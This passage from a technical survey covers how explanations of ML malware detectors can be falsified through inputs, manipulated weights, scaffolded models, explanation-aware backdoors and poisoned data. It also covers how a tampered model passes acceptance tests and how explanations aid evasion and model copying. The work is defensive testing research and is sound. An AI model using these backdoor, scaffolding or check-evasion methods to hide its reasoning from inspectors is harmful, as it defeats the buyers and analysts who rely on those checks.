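Adversarial training is the defence with the most detailed results. Noppel compared ordinary forms of it with versions that also penalise changes in the explanation. The experiments used small colour images and Grad-CAM, and the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Noppel's main measure is the fooling rate, the share of images whose explanation came close enough to the attacker's target, a square. Seven people looked at sample heatmaps and judged which ones counted as close, and Noppel set the limit on the distance to match their votes. That is a better basis for a threshold than a round number. Under a prediction-preserving attack, the fooling rates were:

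| Training method | Ordinary form | Adapted form, trained on attacks on the verdict | Adapted form, trained on prediction-preserving attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD training | 0% | 0% | 99–100% |
| TRADES | 0% | 0% | 0–3% |
| MART | 0% | 0% | 33–69% |
| RAR | – | 0% | 98–99% |

(RAR is an older method that already penalises changes in the explanation. The ranges cover training on targeted and untargeted attacks.)

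Training on the attack the defender expected gave the worst protection for three of the four methods. Noppel does not settle why. Those attacks never change the verdict, so training on them doesn't teach the model to resist attacks that do, and the results suggest that this resistance also stabilizes the explanation. The dissertation's closing summary gives a fooling rate of about 0% for defended models, which matches most of the table but not its last column.

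The ordinary forms were also faster, taking about 95 seconds per round of training compared with about 600 for the adapted ones. A malware team that already hardens its detector against evasion should therefore measure how well its explanations resist manipulation before adopting an adapted form.

Protecting a model's explanations doesn't necessarily protect its verdicts. Models trained with the adapted methods on dual attacks had a fooling rate of at most 1% when they faced such an attack, but they classified only 26–36% of the attacked images correctly. Accuracy on clean images fell by 5 to 21 percentage points. Because a useless explanation can be stable, Noppel also measured how much the explanations of clean images differed from the original model's. For the ordinary methods the difference was small, at most 0.047, compared with the square's initial distance of 0.286 on the same scale.

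None of this has been shown for malware. Hardened malware detectors gave little protection against changes left out of their training, and explanations may have the same weakness.

### Smoothing with a guarantee

Smoothing averages the explanation over many randomly altered copies of the input, so a small change to the input can't move the average far. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* proves a minimum cosine similarity between the smoothed explanations of an input and any altered version within a given Euclidean distance. Adding ten features to an app in Drebin's format moves it a distance of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, so a certificate for ten added features would have to cover at least that distance.

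A simple variant for binary features shows what such a guarantee costs. Make many copies of the app, each of which keeps every feature with probability $p$ and drops the rest. The smoothed relevance of a feature is its average relevance, between 0 and 1, over the copies that contain it. If the attacker adds $r$ features, a copy contains none of them with probability $(1-p)^r$, and the explanation of that copy is the same as before. The smoothed relevance of an original feature can therefore change by at most

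$$1 - (1-p)^r$$

| Share of features kept | Largest change with 10 added features |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.999 |
| 5% | 0.40 |
| 1% | 0.096 |

When each copy keeps 50% of an app's features, the guarantee is too loose to be useful. At 1% it is tight, but each copy of an app with 100 features keeps only about one of them, so the average describes how the detector treats fragments that no longer resemble apps. A tester should therefore repeat the deletion test on the smoothed explanations, because a guarantee of stability is useless if the explanations no longer name the features the detector relies on for the whole app.

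The bound also covers only the original features. Nothing limits the relevance of the ten new ones, so they could all rank above the original features and push them off the analyst's list. Wang and Jia's requirement for EnsembleSHAP covers the altered features, which must appear in the explanation if they changed the verdict.

### Models that explain themselves

A different approach is to build the explanation into the detector. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) presents XSEC, which learns ten typical patterns, or prototypes, for each class. Each prototype has a mask that selects a small set of features. To classify a file, XSEC compares the masked features with each prototype and combines the similarity scores into a verdict. The explanation is the sum of the masks of the predicted class's best-matching prototypes, typically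 three, weighted by their similarity scores.

This reduces accuracy somewhat. In detecting malicious PDF files, XSEC had a false positive rate of 0.70% and a recall of 98.6%, compared with 0.10% and 99.8% for an ordinary neural network. For the scanner with a million files, that would mean about 7,000 false alarms instead of 1,000. These rates are rough because the test sets held only a few thousand files. XSEC sorted Windows malware into families with 94.8% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for the best alternative.

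XSEC's explanations have a stability score of 1.0, as do those of Integrated Gradients. The score measures whether repeated runs on the same file give the same explanation, not whether the explanation resists attack. Repeatability makes an attack test easier to interpret, because any change in XSEC's explanation comes from the altered file. Two runs of LIME on the same PDF files shared only 12% of their top ten features, so a tester could hardly tell an attack's effect from noise.

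One restriction on the attacker is that training fixes the masks, so a file can only influence which of them match best and by how much. With three masks chosen from ten, there are at most 120 combinations for each class, and a feature outside every mask can't appear in an explanation. An attacker therefore probably can't make the explanation list an arbitrary set of features.

But the attacker may not need one, because changing which prototypes match best could be enough to remove a revealing feature from the explanation. The verdict can depend on all the similarity scores, while the explanation shows only the top few for one class, so an explanation-preserving attack might change the verdict through the scores that aren't shown. Shreekumar and colleagues limit how sharply the model's internal representation can change when the input changes slightly, which should make such attacks harder.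 To measure how much harder, a tester would have to run all three attacks on XSEC with full knowledge of its masks and prototypes, and compare the results with those for an ordinary network explained by Integrated Gradients.

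## Testing for explanations falsified through the model or its training data

An attacker who works through submitted files has to falsify explanations one file at a time. Noppel needed about 90 seconds on a desktop graphics card to prepare ten altered images. Someone who supplies or alters the model does the work once, and the change then affects every file, or every file that carries a trigger. This can happen when a company downloads a model, pays an outside service to train one or loses control of a deployed model to an intruder. In each case, the altered model has to pass the checks the company runs before using it, so a tester needs to know what those checks would show.

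### A second model that answers the explainer

LIME and Kernel SHAP submit altered copies of an input and record the scores. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that an operator can answer those queries from a different model. They call this scaffolding:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

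Here $f$ is the model whose reasoning the operator wants to hide, and $\psi$ is one that looks harmless. Slack and colleagues built the switch by altering real records as LIME or SHAP would and training a random forest to tell the altered copies from the originals. LIME fits its linear model to the scores of the altered copies. If the forest recognises all of them, every score in the fit comes from $\psi$, so LIME correctly explains $\psi$, which is never used to score real inputs.

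The experiments used records of criminal defendants (COMPAS), US communities and German loan applicants, not malware. In each case $f$ decided on race or gender alone. For one defendant, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 before the attack and 0 afterwards, while the coefficient of an irrelevant feature rose from 0 to 0.42. The table shows how often the feature that $\psi$ used replaced the sensitive one at the top of the explanation.

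| Data | LIME misled | SHAP misled | Verdicts that still matched $f$ in the SHAP version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The version built against LIME reproduced every verdict of $f$. The version built against SHAP changed 9–25% of them, because the forest misclassified some real records as altered. SHAP fills in missing values from background data, so its altered copies look more realistic. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022), which presents methods for detecting scaffolding and repairing the explanations, also finds SHAP easier to defend than LIME for this reason.

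The attack worked equally well when Slack and colleagues changed how LIME measures distance or how quickly it discounts distant copies. But LIME became very vulnerable once the forest's F1 exceeded about 0.8. A tester can measure the same thing for a malware detector by training a classifier to separate real apps from the explainer's altered ones. If the classifier separates them well, an untrusted operator could train one too, and a LIME explanation from that operator is poor evidence.

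Restricting the explainer to valid inputs, as El-Mahmoud and colleagues did for network traffic, would defeat a scaffold that switches models only when an input is invalid. A scaffold could still switch models when an input is valid but unusual.

### The same verdicts with different scores

A buyer who receives the model can rule out a hidden second model by checking that every answer comes from the one network, but the explanations can still be falsified. Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) showed this in *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* with Makrut, an attack that changes the weights of a single model. It works because buyers usually test verdicts ("hard labels"), while LIME explains scores ("soft labels"), which can vary a great deal without changing the verdict.

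Here is an invented detector with a threshold of 0.5 and an app with two features. LIME switches each feature on and off:

| Features left in the app | Verdict | Honest score | Manipulated score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sends text messages, game library | Malicious | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Sends text messages | Malicious | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Game library | Benign | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Neither | Benign | 0.10 | 0.02 |

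Both versions give the same verdicts, which depend only on whether the app sends text messages. In the honest version, sending text messages adds 0.80 to the score and the game library adds 0.05, so LIME reports those two numbers. In the manipulated version, LIME reports 0.50 and 0.46, so an analyst would think the game library mattered almost as much as sending text messages.

Hegde and colleagues used the gap to make all of a model's explanations uninformative, to hide the features behind an unfair model's decisions, and to produce a chosen explanation when a trigger is present. They tested Makrut on photographs and on COMPAS.

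Two simple checks might expose a model like the invented one. A tester could run LIME on the verdicts, coded as 0 and 1, as well as on the scores. For both versions, LIME would then assign a coefficient of 1 to sending text messages and 0 to the game library, which contradicts the manipulated explanation. The tester could also check calibration, meaning whether about 52% of real files with a score of 0.52 are malicious. Neither check is conclusive. An attacker could also change the verdicts on LIME's altered copies, since an ordinary test set contains nothing like them. Poor calibration is also common in detectors that nobody has manipulated.

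### A backdoor in an Android detector

Scaffolding and the first two uses of Makrut affect explanations in general, whereas a backdoor has no effect until a file carries the trigger. Baniecki and Biecek describe a backdoor attack as two changes, one to the model and one to the input. A buyer who tests with ordinary files examines the changed model without the changed input.

The most relevant experiment for malware comes from Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, in *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, first published in 2023 and included in Noppel's dissertation. The attacker starts with a well-trained network and trains it a little further on a mixture of clean files and files with the trigger. The training minimises

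$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{CE}}(x_i, y_i) + \lambda\, d\big(h(x_i), r_i\big)$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual error on the verdict $y_i$, $h(x_i)$ is the model's explanation and $r_i$ is the explanation the attacker wants. For clean files, $y_i$ is the true label and $r_i$ is the original network's explanation, so the model appears unchanged. For malware with the trigger, $y_i$ is "benign" and $r_i$ is a false explanation. This is the same kind of weighted sum as in attacks through the file, except that the attacker adjusts the model's weights and not the input.

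The experiment used 129,728 Android apps, of which 12,735 were malicious. The detector was a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons that took Drebin's features as input. The training and validation apps dated from 2014. The test apps, which made up half of the collection, dated from 2015 and 2016. The trigger was a set of ten network addresses that were rare in the training data and that an attacker can add without breaking an app. The false explanation consisted of the ten features most common in benign apps. The explanation method was the plain gradient.

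Over ten repetitions, the manipulated networks classified all malware with the trigger as benign. The top ten features in the explanations matched the attacker's list with an average overlap of 0.999. The original network served as a control. Its recall was 70.0% without the trigger and 70.2% with it, so the addresses alone did not reduce detection.

Noppel prints both explanations for one malicious app. Asterisks mark the features that appear in both lists:

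| Rank | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | SYSTEM_ALERT_WINDOW | ACCESS_NETWORK_STATE* |
| 2 | PACKAGE_REMOVED | getPackageInfo |
| 3 | CREATE_SHORTCUT | printStackTrace* |
| 4 | An activity named coverscreen.SA | Read/write external storage |
| 5 | getCellLocation | Base64 obfuscation |
| 6 | READ_PHONE_STATE | getSystemService* |
| 7 | printStackTrace* | INTERNET |
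| 8 | getSystemService* | getActiveNetworkInfo |
| 9 | Runtime.exec | LAUNCHER |
| 10 | ACCESS_NETWORK_STATE* | MAIN |

Three of the ten features remain, so the top-10 overlap is 30%. All three are also on the attacker's list, so their presence doesn't mean the attack partly failed. The analyst no longer sees the call that locates the phone, the permission to read its state or the call that runs system commands. The remaining features could describe almost any app that uses the internet.

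The attack may be detectable because every triggered app gets nearly the same list. An operator could look for benign verdicts with identical explanations, although some ordinary apps would also match because the listed features are so common. In later work on images, Noppel removed this limitation by letting the trigger control only the verdict and altering each image to produce a suitable explanation.

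### What an acceptance test would show

The manipulated network also has to look normal on files without the trigger. These are its average results:

| | Original network | Backdoored network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F1 | 0.679 | 0.672 |
| Precision | 65.9% | 57.4% |
| Recall | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| Alerts per 100 malicious apps in the test | 106 | 141 |
| False alarms among them | 36 | 60 |

A buyer who compared only F1 would see a change of 0.007 and accept the model, because the rise in recall almost cancels the fall in precision. An analyst would notice the two-thirds rise in false alarms. (The last two rows are calculated from precision and recall: 70 / 0.659 = 106 and 81 / 0.574 = 141.) Noppel writes that the manipulated networks lean towards benign verdicts, but their higher recall and lower precision mean that they flag more apps.

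Testing precision and recall separately helps, but not reliably. Across the ten repetitions, the standard deviation was 9 percentage points for precision and 7 for recall, so some of the networks may have been much closer to the original than the average was. An attacker can train ten networks and deliver the one that looks most normal. An attacker who also sets the threshold can trade some of the extra recall for precision.

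Buyers often have no unmanipulated version of the model to compare with, and an F1 of 0.67 wouldn't look suspicious by itself because it was in line with earlier results on this data. Changes in explanations are also hard to judge. On files without the trigger, the top ten features of the original and manipulated networks overlapped by 0.883 on average, or about one changed feature per list. That could be a trace of the attack, but a few more rounds of ordinary training might change the lists as much, so a tester would need to measure that effect first.

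The buyer can't feasibly search for the trigger if they have to find the whole combination, because even 1,000 candidate addresses form about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ sets of ten. The search could be easier if part of the trigger already lowers the score, so it is still worth trying to add rare features a few at a time and watch the scores.

### Several explanation methods, noise and smoothing

Noppel tried three general checks on backdoored image classifiers. The first was to explain each image with several methods. For images with the trigger, the table gives the average distance between the explanation and the attacker's target, so a small distance means the attack worked. Relevance-CAM is a method related to Grad-CAM.

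| Method the attack was built for | Explained with gradients | Explained with Grad-CAM | Explained with Relevance-CAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradients | 0.120 | 1.517 | 1.613 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.315 | 0.043 | 0.350 |
| Relevance-CAM | 2.310 | 0.581 | 0.057 |
| All three | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

An attack on one explanation method mostly failed against the others, though it carried over somewhat between the two related methods. But an attacker who expected all three could mislead them all. A second explanation method therefore helps most if the supplier can't predict it. The Drebin results cover only the gradient method the attack targeted, so a buyer who used Integrated Gradients or SHAP might have seen something different.

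Since honest explanation methods also disagree, the comparison needs a baseline from a trusted detector on the same files.

Adding random noise to the images was meant to disrupt the trigger, but accuracy on clean images began to fall at a noise level of 0.25 standard deviations, while the attack's success rate held until 2.5. Noppel didn't test an attacker who had prepared for noise, but these results suggest that preparation would hardly have been necessary.

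Smoothing, which here averaged the gradient explanations of 50 noisy copies of each image, did a little better. It increased the distance from the attacker's target by 0.112 in a dual attack. But when the attacker included smoothing in the training, the distance fell to 0.011 and the model still misclassified every triggered image.

### Defences that read explanations

If an explanation has not been falsified, it often exposes an ordinary backdoor by highlighting the trigger that caused the wrong verdict. SentiNet and Februus, two defences for image classifiers, rely on this. SentiNet cuts out the region that Grad-CAM marks as most relevant, pastes it onto clean images and checks whether their verdicts change. Februus removes the marked region and fills in the gap before classifying the image.

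Noppel tested both against a backdoor trained to change the verdict and keep the original explanation:

| Measurement | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor that preserves the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap between SentiNet's region and the trigger | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Accuracy in separating triggered from clean images with SentiNet's measurements (50% is guessing) | 99% | 61% |
| Attack success after Februus | 6.3% | 99.9% |

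Both defences failed because they searched where the explanation pointed. The attack didn't have to be designed for the rest of either system.

Noppel and colleagues consider this kind of attack practically useless for malware, because a person would see the explanation contradict the benign verdict. A program that only looks for triggers in explanations would not detect the contradiction, so anyone testing one should build a backdoor that targets its explanation method.

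### Cleaning a model after delivery

A buyer who has the weights can try to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for malware classifiers that needs clean data equal to about 1% of the training set. The method identifies neurons that appear to carry the backdoor, then trains the model further while reversing the usual updates to those neurons. On Windows and Android malware, it reduced the attack success rate from 100% to almost zero.

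They evaluated backdoors that change verdicts and measured verdicts afterwards. One of their measures is

$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta\mathrm{ASR}) - \max(0, \Delta\mathrm{Acc}) + 1}{2}$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{ASR}$ is the fall in attack success and $\Delta\mathrm{Acc}$ the fall in accuracy on clean files. If attack success drops from 100% to 1% and accuracy drops by 3 points, the score is 0.98. It would still be 0.98 if every triggered file kept its false explanation. A test of cleaning should therefore also report the overlap with the attacker's list, before and after.

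Noppel leaves open whether cleaning methods for ordinary backdoors also remove those that falsify explanations. The doubt is greatest for prediction-preserving backdoors, because many cleaning methods look for neurons that cause wrong verdicts, and these backdoors never cause any.

In *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024) measured how a defence affected the explanations of image classifiers. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between other layers using values learned in training. They found that the attacks change these values, so they replaced the layers with ones that compute the scaling from the current images. For a dual attack explained with Grad-CAM, this reduced attack success from 100% to 1% and the distance from the original explanation from 0.35 to 0.04.

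The results were weaker for plain gradients, the method used in the Drebin experiment. On traffic signs, an explanation-preserving attack still succeeded 57% of the time after the repair. The repair works only on networks that have these layers, and Kadir and colleagues showed that the attacks succeed on networks without them. A supplier who expects the repair might deliver a network without these layers.

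### Falsifying explanations through training data alone

A data supplier has less control than a model supplier. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Outcome Interpretations of Predictive Models* (Zhang, Gao and Su, 2021) presents the early attack that surrounds each target with poisoned samples. In a master's thesis that Noppel describes, the attacker tried to plant a full explanation-aware backdoor through data, and had to alter every training batch, with around 100 optimisation steps for each. The attack worked in some settings, but a different graphics card or batch order was enough to make it fail.

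A developer can take advantage of that fragility by shuffling supplied data and choosing the random seed after the data arrives, which takes almost no effort.

It might not stop the poisoning version of Makrut. In that version, the attacker adds training samples that resemble LIME's altered inputs, with labels that teach the model how to respond to them. Few real inputs look like these, so accuracy on ordinary test data may not drop. In malware detection, many of these samples would be odd apps, such as ones that call a protected function without the permission it requires. A developer could count such apps in the training data and retrain without them to see whether LIME's explanations change. Hegde and colleagues didn't test the attack on malware detectors, so it's unclear how many samples an attacker would need.

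### What a buyer can check

The possible tests depend mostly on what the seller hands over.

| Access | Useful tests | What can still go unnoticed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Submitting files | Precision, recall and false positive rate on the buyer's own recent files; LIME on scores and on verdicts; explanations of a substitute model | A backdoor whose trigger isn't in the test files |
| The model's weights | Explanation methods the seller couldn't predict; comparison with the buyer's own detector; cleaning with trusted data | An attack that anticipated the methods; a false explanation that survives cleaning |
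| Training data and procedure | Inspecting the data; retraining several times and comparing verdicts and explanations | Poisoned data that the buyer also uses for retraining |

Warnecke and colleagues trained a substitute model and explained that instead of the original, an approach that deserves more attention. If a buyer trains the substitute only on verdicts for real files, a scaffold has to answer with the model it was built to hide, and a manipulated score has no effect because the substitute isn't trained on it. The approach should therefore avoid both scaffolding and the basic form of Makrut, although nobody seems to have tested it for this purpose. Because a substitute's top features only partly match the original's, it could reveal a heavy reliance on play.google.com but couldn't confirm the reasons for a single verdict.

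A buyer with access to the training process can retrain the detector five or ten times to learn how much recall, precision and the top ten features normally vary. With that baseline, the buyer could judge whether a difference in recall between 81% and 70%, or an overlap of 0.883, is unusual.

No level of access lets a buyer be certain that a model is free of tampering. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a seller can add to any model a backdoor that nobody can detect by submitting inputs. The backdoor relies on digital signatures, so finding a working trigger would be as hard as forging a signature. For certain training methods, even a buyer who has the weights and the training data can't detect the backdoor, and the seller needs to tamper only with the random numbers used in training. These proofs concern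 a model's verdicts rather than its explanations, and they don't describe any known attack on a malware detector. Still, they are a reason for a buyer who supervises the training to supply the random numbers as well.

Buyers can at least find out how sensitive their own checks are. A test team can plant a known Drebin-style backdoor in a copy of its detector, mix that copy with several honestly trained detectors, and give them all to the people who run the acceptance test. If those people can't pick out the altered copy, their approval of a seller's model is weak evidence that the model is clean.

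## Measuring what explanations reveal to an attacker

Accurate explanations can help attackers too. When Drebin reports that a GoldDream app communicates with lebar.gicp.net, an analyst can block that address, but the app's author also learns which address to replace.

A plain gradient reveals more to an attacker than Drebin's own explanations do. Drebin explains a malicious verdict by listing only the largest positive weights, which leaves out the features with negative weights that an attacker who can only add features needs. A gradient also covers features that the app lacks, and for a linear detector like Drebin, one gradient contains all 545,000 weights.

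### Success with and without explanations

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, define the quantity to measure as a difference:

$$\Delta = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q)$$

A tester can measure how much explanations help an attacker by comparing an attack's success with and without them, while keeping the detector's ordinary output, the attacker's prior knowledge and the number of queries the same. Suppose two attackers get the same 500 detected files, the same list of possible changes and 20 queries per file. The first sees only verdicts and evades detection with 300 files. The second also sees the top five reasons for each verdict and succeeds with 390, so the explanations raise the success rate by 18 percentage points, from 60% to 78%. If the second attacker had also received scores, the difference would combine the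 effects of the scores and the explanations.

McFadden and colleagues call this kind of equal treatment "attacker parity". One request for a Kernel SHAP explanation can make the detector score thousands of altered files, which makes parity harder to achieve. A tester should therefore count both the attacker's requests and the scores computed to answer them.

The attack without explanations also has to be strong, or the difference will be too large. A small difference may only mean that attackers don't need explanations. REPLICANT used only verdicts and still evaded detection 96.6% of the time in matched pairs, so explanations could have added at most 3.4 percentage points. They might still have reduced the number of submissions, which is worth measuring separately.

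### Evasion guided by explanations

*Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors using Control Flow Graphs* (Wheeler, Aryal and Gupta, 2026) describes an attack on a Windows malware detector. A control flow graph maps the order in which parts of a program can run. The detector turns this graph into a sequence of function names, reads 16 of them and classifies the sequence with RoBERTa, a language model. The attacker has white-box access and uses Integrated Gradients to find the names that count towards a malicious verdict. The attacker then replaces those names with invented ones and repeats this for up to five rounds.

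Wheeler and colleagues report success rates close to 100% on a small dataset and 94% on a larger one. Those figures leave out files in which no function name counted towards a malicious verdict, so that the attack had nothing to replace. A real attacker would have failed with those files. The table gives averages over three trials, each with 2,500 malicious files:

| Rounds allowed | Small dataset, all files | Small dataset, after exclusions | Large dataset, all files | Large dataset, after exclusions |
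| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 87.7% | 97.2% | 61.5% | 85.4% |
| 2 | 88.5% | 93.8% | 65.5% | 95.3% |
| 3 | 91.4% | 99.4% | 69.9% | 97.0% |
| 5 | 90.8% | 99.7% | 67.4% | 88.2% |

The experiment had no control attack without explanations, so it can't show how much Integrated Gradients contributed. Because the detector's input was only 16 names, it might also have failed if the attack had replaced the same number of names at random. Wheeler and colleagues changed only the extracted sequences and didn't rebuild any working programs.

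Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021) included a control in *Measuring Vulnerabilities of Malware Detectors with Explainability-Guided Evasion Attacks*. They added 75 features to Android malware, choosing them in two ways. The control attack chose features that were much more common in one class than in the other. The second attack used SHAP values to find features that strongly affected the score and that it could change in many apps. Both attacks produced real apps, which they also submitted to 60 antivirus engines on VirusTotal.

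| Malware | Detected by LightGBM | Engines flagging it, of 60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 96.9% | 33.7 |
| Features chosen by frequency | 76.9% | 27.4 |
| Features chosen with SHAP | 14.4% | 23.3 |

Using SHAP lowered LightGBM's detection rate by a further 62.5 percentage points but helped the malware evade only about four more engines. According to the paper's summary, the attack bypassed an average of 36.69 of the 60 engines, but 26.31 had already missed the unaltered malware.

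How much an explanation helps an attacker also depends on how many features the attacker can change. For one app that Sun and colleagues examined, changing 13 to 16 features chosen with SHAP was enough to flip a linear detector's verdict, compared with 62 chosen by frequency. With a limit of ten features, both attacks would fail; with 20, only the SHAP attack would work; and with 75, both would.

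*Tarallo* (Digregorio et al., 2025) reports a similar pattern for a detector that reads the sequence of API calls a program makes while running. With added calls limited to 20%, an attack guided by gradients succeeded 97.4% of the time and random additions succeeded 26.7% of the time. At a limit of 70%, the rates were 98.6% and 70.2%. A tester who used only the looser limit would report a gap of 28 percentage points instead of 71.

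In the experiments by Wheeler, Sun and their colleagues, the attackers computed the explanations from a model they fully knew, so they would have learned nothing new from published explanations. The experiments show that attributions can be a good guide to evasion, but an operator deciding whether to publish them needs a comparison that uses attackers with only an outsider's access.

### Choosing a backdoor trigger

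In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) used SHAP to choose the features for a backdoor trigger. As in the earlier tests of poisoned retraining data, the attacker can't change the labels and has to plant the trigger in benign files.

SHAP values summed over many files show which features the model generally associates with benign software and which have little influence. An attacker can build a backdoor trigger from either kind of feature. Severi and colleagues tested this attack on classifiers for Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps, and reported high success rates in several scenarios. They also found the poisoned files hard to detect because benign software is varied.

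One published explanation wouldn't provide these sums, but thousands might. To measure the risk, a tester could give the attacker a fixed number of published explanations and compare the resulting trigger with one of the same size chosen without explanations. Both attacks should use the same number of poisoned files.

A defence called XRand adds randomness to published feature scores to make them less useful for choosing triggers. According to Oksuz and colleagues, researchers have tested it for that purpose but not against attempts to copy a model or expose its data.

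### Copying the detector and exposing data

An attacker with a good copy of a detector can test malware on the copy without submitting anything to the real one. Oksuz and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, 13 of which concern copying a model. Most used images or tables of ordinary data, so their numbers don't directly apply to malware.

In one experiment, Milli and colleagues copied a classifier of handwritten digits. The copy reached 95% accuracy after ten queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 that returned only labels. Each gradient for a 28 × 28 image contains 784 values, so even ten queries gave the attacker plenty of information, and a limit on the number of queries would do little to prevent such an attack.

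Yan and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by training copies with and without explanations in the same experimental design. Explanations raised the copies' accuracy by 1.25 and 1.53 percentage points on two simple image datasets, and by 9.25 and 7.45 points on two harder ones.

Counterfactual explanations are particularly risky because they describe a similar input that would get a different verdict. In a malware scanner, such an explanation could amount to instructions for evasion. The author of a Trojan that needs permission to send text messages gains little from learning that the app would pass without it, but can simply add a library if the explanation shows that the app would pass with that library included.

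Explanations can also help an attacker guess whether a particular file was in the training data, an attack known as membership inference. A malware author might use this to find out whether a security company has already collected a new sample. Ezzeddine and colleagues found in an experiment with brain recordings that counterfactual explanations raised the accuracy of such guesses from 58% to 77%. Elsewhere the effect was close to zero, so a tester has to measure it on the detector being evaluated.

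An attack's average accuracy can hide a serious risk. Liu and colleagues' attack on image classifiers identified 2.2–3.7% of training images while wrongly labeling only 0.1% of other images as training images. The attacker finds few training images but can be fairly confident about those it finds. Part of the success came from a new way of querying the model that also worked without explanations, so only some of the leakage can be attributed to explanations.

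A third kind of attack reconstructs the input from its explanation. Drebin's explanations make this partly unnecessary, because they show network addresses and component names in plain text. If a company scans an internal app, anyone who obtains the report may learn the names of the company's private servers. Encrypting stored reports and restricting access to them would help, but changing how the detector is trained would not.

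### Attackers can compute their own explanations

Withholding explanations may not stop these attacks, because an attacker can train a substitute model on the detector's verdicts or scores and then generate explanations from the substitute. Oksuz and colleagues describe attacks on image classifiers in which a substitute's explanations gave the attacker part of the advantage that the target's own explanations would have given.

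The same probably applies to malware, because a malware author with similar access could train a substitute model like the one Warnecke and colleagues built for outside auditors. Tests without published explanations should therefore include an attacker who computes explanations from a substitute. Otherwise, the tester will overestimate how much withholding explanations protects the detector.

Adding noise to published explanations has had mixed results. In one experiment on attacks that copy image classifiers, noise changed the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 points. In another, a combination of noise and simplification reduced membership leakage by 46.5–95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. A test of this defense should let the attacker request several explanations of the same file, because averaging them could remove most of the noise.

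### Explanations as a test for fragile features

Testers can use the same information to find weaknesses before an attacker does. If a detector relies on a few features, an attacker may need only a few changes to evade it. Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, tested whether detectors are harder to evade when relevance is spread evenly. One of their two measures of evenness is

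$$E_2 = \frac{1}{m}\,\frac{\sum_i |r_i|}{\max_i |r_i|}$$

where $r_i$ are the relevance scores of the $m$ features considered. For GoldDream's five main features this gives 3.67 / (5 × 1.07) = 0.69. Five equal scores would give 1, and a single non-zero score would give 0.2.

Melis and colleagues compared five detectors that use Drebin's features. One of them, Sec-SVM, limits the size of every weight so that no single feature dominates. They then attacked each detector by adding features and calculated the Spearman correlation between robustness and the evenness of Integrated Gradients attributions:

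| Detector | Apps from 2010–2012 | Apps from 2014–2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Ridge regression | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The link between evenness and robustness is strong on the older apps and much weaker on the newer ones. Plain gradients were an unreliable indicator of robustness. For the nonlinear model on the newer apps, the correlation between gradient evenness and robustness was −0.52, so more even gradients went with less robustness. For the linear models, the gradient is the same for every app, so this correlation can't be computed.

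Computing evenness takes one or a few dozen gradients per file, whereas an attack can take thousands. That makes evenness useful for deciding which detectors to attack first, but it can't replace the attack, because a more even explanation doesn't always mean that evasion is harder. In the paper's own examples, Sec-SVM's explanation was more even for a FakeInstaller app (0.66) than for a Plankton app (0.53), yet evading it took 31 added features for the first and 39 for the second.

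The measure can also fail completely for a monotone detector. If such a detector relied on one feature, its evenness would be as low as possible, but no attacker could evade it by adding features. Melis and colleagues tested only attacks that add a small number of yes-or-no features, and they say other kinds of data would need a different measure.

Explanations can also show which parts of an attack worked, which a success rate alone cannot. In *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, Amich and Eshete (2021) applied LIME or SHAP to attacked inputs and checked whether each change pushed the model towards the wrong verdict. They studied seven malware classifiers and one image classifier, changing only the features the models read. On average, 36% of the changes pushed the model away from the wrong verdict, and in 45% of attacked inputs the link between the changes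 and the wrong verdict was weak.

They then used explanations to choose the changes, and accuracy under attack fell by a further 13.4 points on average. For LightGBM on Windows files, it fell from 56.1% to 27.2%. For a neural network on the same data, it fell only from 12.1% to 11.7%, since the unguided attack had already removed most of the network's accuracy. They don't report how many features each attack changed, so the number may have differed between attacks.

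The diagnosis depends on the explanation method. The guided attack evaded a random forest every time, even though 51% of its changes were counterproductive according to LIME. A few strong changes may have outweighed many weak ones, or LIME's assessment may have been wrong. A tester can check by undoing the changes one at a time and measuring the score each time.

Once testers have found fragile features, developers can remove them and retrain. Sun and colleagues removed the 220 features that their SHAP-based method ranked highest. The new detector caught 87.8% of unaltered malware, compared with 96.9% for the original in the earlier test. But it caught about 78% of a set of attacked files, compared with less than 15% for the original.

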